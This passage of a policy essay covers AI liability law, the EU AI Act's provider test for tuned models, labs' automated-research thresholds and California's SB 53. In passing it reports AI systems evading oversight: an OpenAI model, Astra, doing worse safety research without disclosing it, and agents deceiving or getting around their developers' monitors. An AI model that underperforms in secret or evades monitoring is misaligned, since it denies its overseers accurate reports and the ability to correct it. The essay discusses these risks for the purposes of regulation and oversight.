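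Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, property damage, or loss of data. Air Canada's passenger could not have used it to recover the price of a ticket. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs most claims about financial loss or discrimination, and it varies from one country to another.

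### Who provides a model tuned from another

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Like AB 316, it includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system, which is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. But the Act assigns every duty to a person or organisation.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that puts a system or model on the market under its own name, whether it developed the product itself or had it developed. A lab that left all the development to AI agents would still be the provider. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system professionally. For high-risk uses such as hiring, providers will have to design systems that people can oversee, and deployers will have to assign that oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out. These duties are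 based on the assumption that AI acts with some independence, and they are meant to preserve a person's ability to check and reject what it does.

The provider is harder to identify when one company tunes another's general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company that does the tuning becomes a provider if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission looks at whether the changes used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, according to its *General FAQ*.

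Olmo 3 shows how much that is. A common approximation for this kind of model is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Olmo 3's main training run, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 1.06 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold of one third is about 3.5 × 10^23. Suppose a company tuned the model on a set the size of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, or about 4.3 billion tokens. One pass would take about 8.3 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of the original training. The company would have to repeat the set more than 400 times to reach the threshold.

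If a company can't find out how much computing power the original model took, it uses a fixed figure instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The tuned Olmo 3 would be far below the lower figure.

A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes should not have to meet all the obligations. That aim is sensible. However, computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes, even though companies can usually work out in advance how much they will use. DeepSeek's examples and the insecure code used by Cloud and colleagues each changed a model's behaviour greatly with comparatively little training.

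Companies below the threshold may still have duties as the provider or deployer of a system built on the model. Under the product liability directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, however much computing the modification used. A company could therefore be liable for a dangerous chatbot without being the legal provider of the model inside it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that a company that crosses the threshold is responsible as a provider only for its own modification.

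The one-third test doesn't apply to a company that tunes its own model. Orrick explains that anything the original provider develops from the same large pre-training run is legally the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. If a lab's agents put one base model through ten rounds of tuning, the lab would still be the provider of a single model, however much its behaviour had changed. It is therefore clear who is responsible, but the legal category doesn't reflect how much of the finished model was the agents' work.

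### Thresholds for automated research

AI companies try to measure how much AI research is automated in their safety policies. Each of the three leading American labs has set a level of automation at which it plans stronger precautions. The labs worry partly that AI could improve faster than anyone can prepare for, and partly that the systems doing the research could interfere with their successors.

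The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways to reach its threshold. The first is met if the company's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as no more than five times what the people cost. The second is met if AI capabilities progress twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

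Anthropic illustrates "twice as fast" with a company that normally triples both its computing power for training and the efficiency with which it uses that power each year. This is a ninefold gain per year, or an 81-fold gain over two years. Progress is twice as fast when the company achieves the 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough to do this.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be producing a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had worked out adequate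 safeguards. OpenAI claims to have built an automated research intern, so it seems to be approaching the High level, although an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has separate levels for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates and for AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached.

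These thresholds measure how fast research progresses and how far AI could replace staff. None depends on who chooses the research questions, so Anthropic could cross its threshold while its staff still set the purpose of every project.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its models did not meet the threshold. It rated the risk from automated research as low. It was also less confident than before because, as Webull reported, its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, and tests that a model nearly always passes can't measure how much better the next model is.

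The private version of the report was more doubtful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes its statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR, which had access to both versions, calculated that figures in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

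The measurements are too rough to settle a difference of that size. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled by October, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who had not seen the private evidence, read the same published findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The dispute over how much of the speed-up is due to AI may matter less here than it appears, since the policy requires only that a substantial contribution be plausible. Even Tadepalli's lower estimate, 44%, would arguably be enough.

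Anthropic then changed its position in the documents for its stock market listing. On 2 November it said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a safety document for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model, in which it said it was uncertain but did not think the model met the threshold. The next day it said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the policy applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling.

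It makes sense to count expectations because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company built the models, so a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than past results, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

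Anthropic also wrote the threshold it was applying, and has changed it. Until early 2026, one of the policy's thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that more detailed definitions have replaced simple ones. The detail makes the current threshold easier to apply, but a company that revises a threshold as its models approach it will always be suspected of changing it so that they don't cross it. METR had already found, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

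Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It also plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats from staff and AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". Its stricter recommendations for the whole industry would require a developer to make a strong argument that not even its chief executive could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and to consider whether AI systems had manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because rivals with weaker protections might pull ahead. It has promised to stay in line with the recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

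### Internal use and loss of control

Some laws now cover the same risks as companies' voluntary policies. California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from using their models internally, such as a model getting around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

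Unlike AB 316, SB 53 makes the AI's independence part of what it regulates. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The listed kinds include a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight", and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

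Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or injury. So does a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's finding that Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it would therefore not automatically be reportable, because someone would first have to judge whether the increase in risk was material.

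Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. But according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so California may not be able to enforce the policy's promises, including its threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the California law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

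According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control over the model. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the code, providers should consider whether a model can evade oversight or automate AI research.

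European law is less explicit about internal use. The Act's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the market, and its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that affect nobody outside. The preamble adds that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. A regulator could rely on that sentence to apply the Act to a lab that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one, but the lab could reply that it has not put anything on the market. SB 53 avoids this argument by explicitly mentioning internal use.

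### Autonomy as an excuse and as a trigger

AB 316 and the product liability directive make it largely irrelevant how independently an AI system worked, so injured people don't have to reconstruct a process that the company itself may not fully understand. The parents of the child in hospital need to know that the chatbot was dangerous, and the company can work out whether an engineer or an AI agent wrote the filter.

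Liability rules work less well when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. A developer worth $10 billion can lose only that much even if it causes $100 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Liability rules also apply only after someone has been hurt. If AI agents took over most of a lab's research and nothing went wrong, no one would have a claim, even if the staff no longer understood the work well enough to stop it. A duty that begins at a certain level of automation can apply before any harm occurs.

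Such duties depend on measurements of the automation, however, and at present the companies make most of them. A company gains nothing in a California court by exaggerating how independent its AI is, but it may avoid extra precautions by underestimating how much AI speeds up its research. Even an honest company may be unable to tell a speedup of 1.97 times from one of 2. A regulator could reduce both problems by attaching some duties to facts that are easier to check, such as whether a lab lets agents change its training systems without a person's approval.

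The records that companies keep to meet such duties could also affect whether they are liable later. AB 316 lets a defendant argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. That argument is much harder to make if the company warned, in a risk assessment filed with the state three months earlier, that its agents were getting around their monitors. Such a warning helps anyone the agents later harm, but the prospect of liability also gives the company a reason to word the assessment cautiously or to investigate risks less thoroughly.
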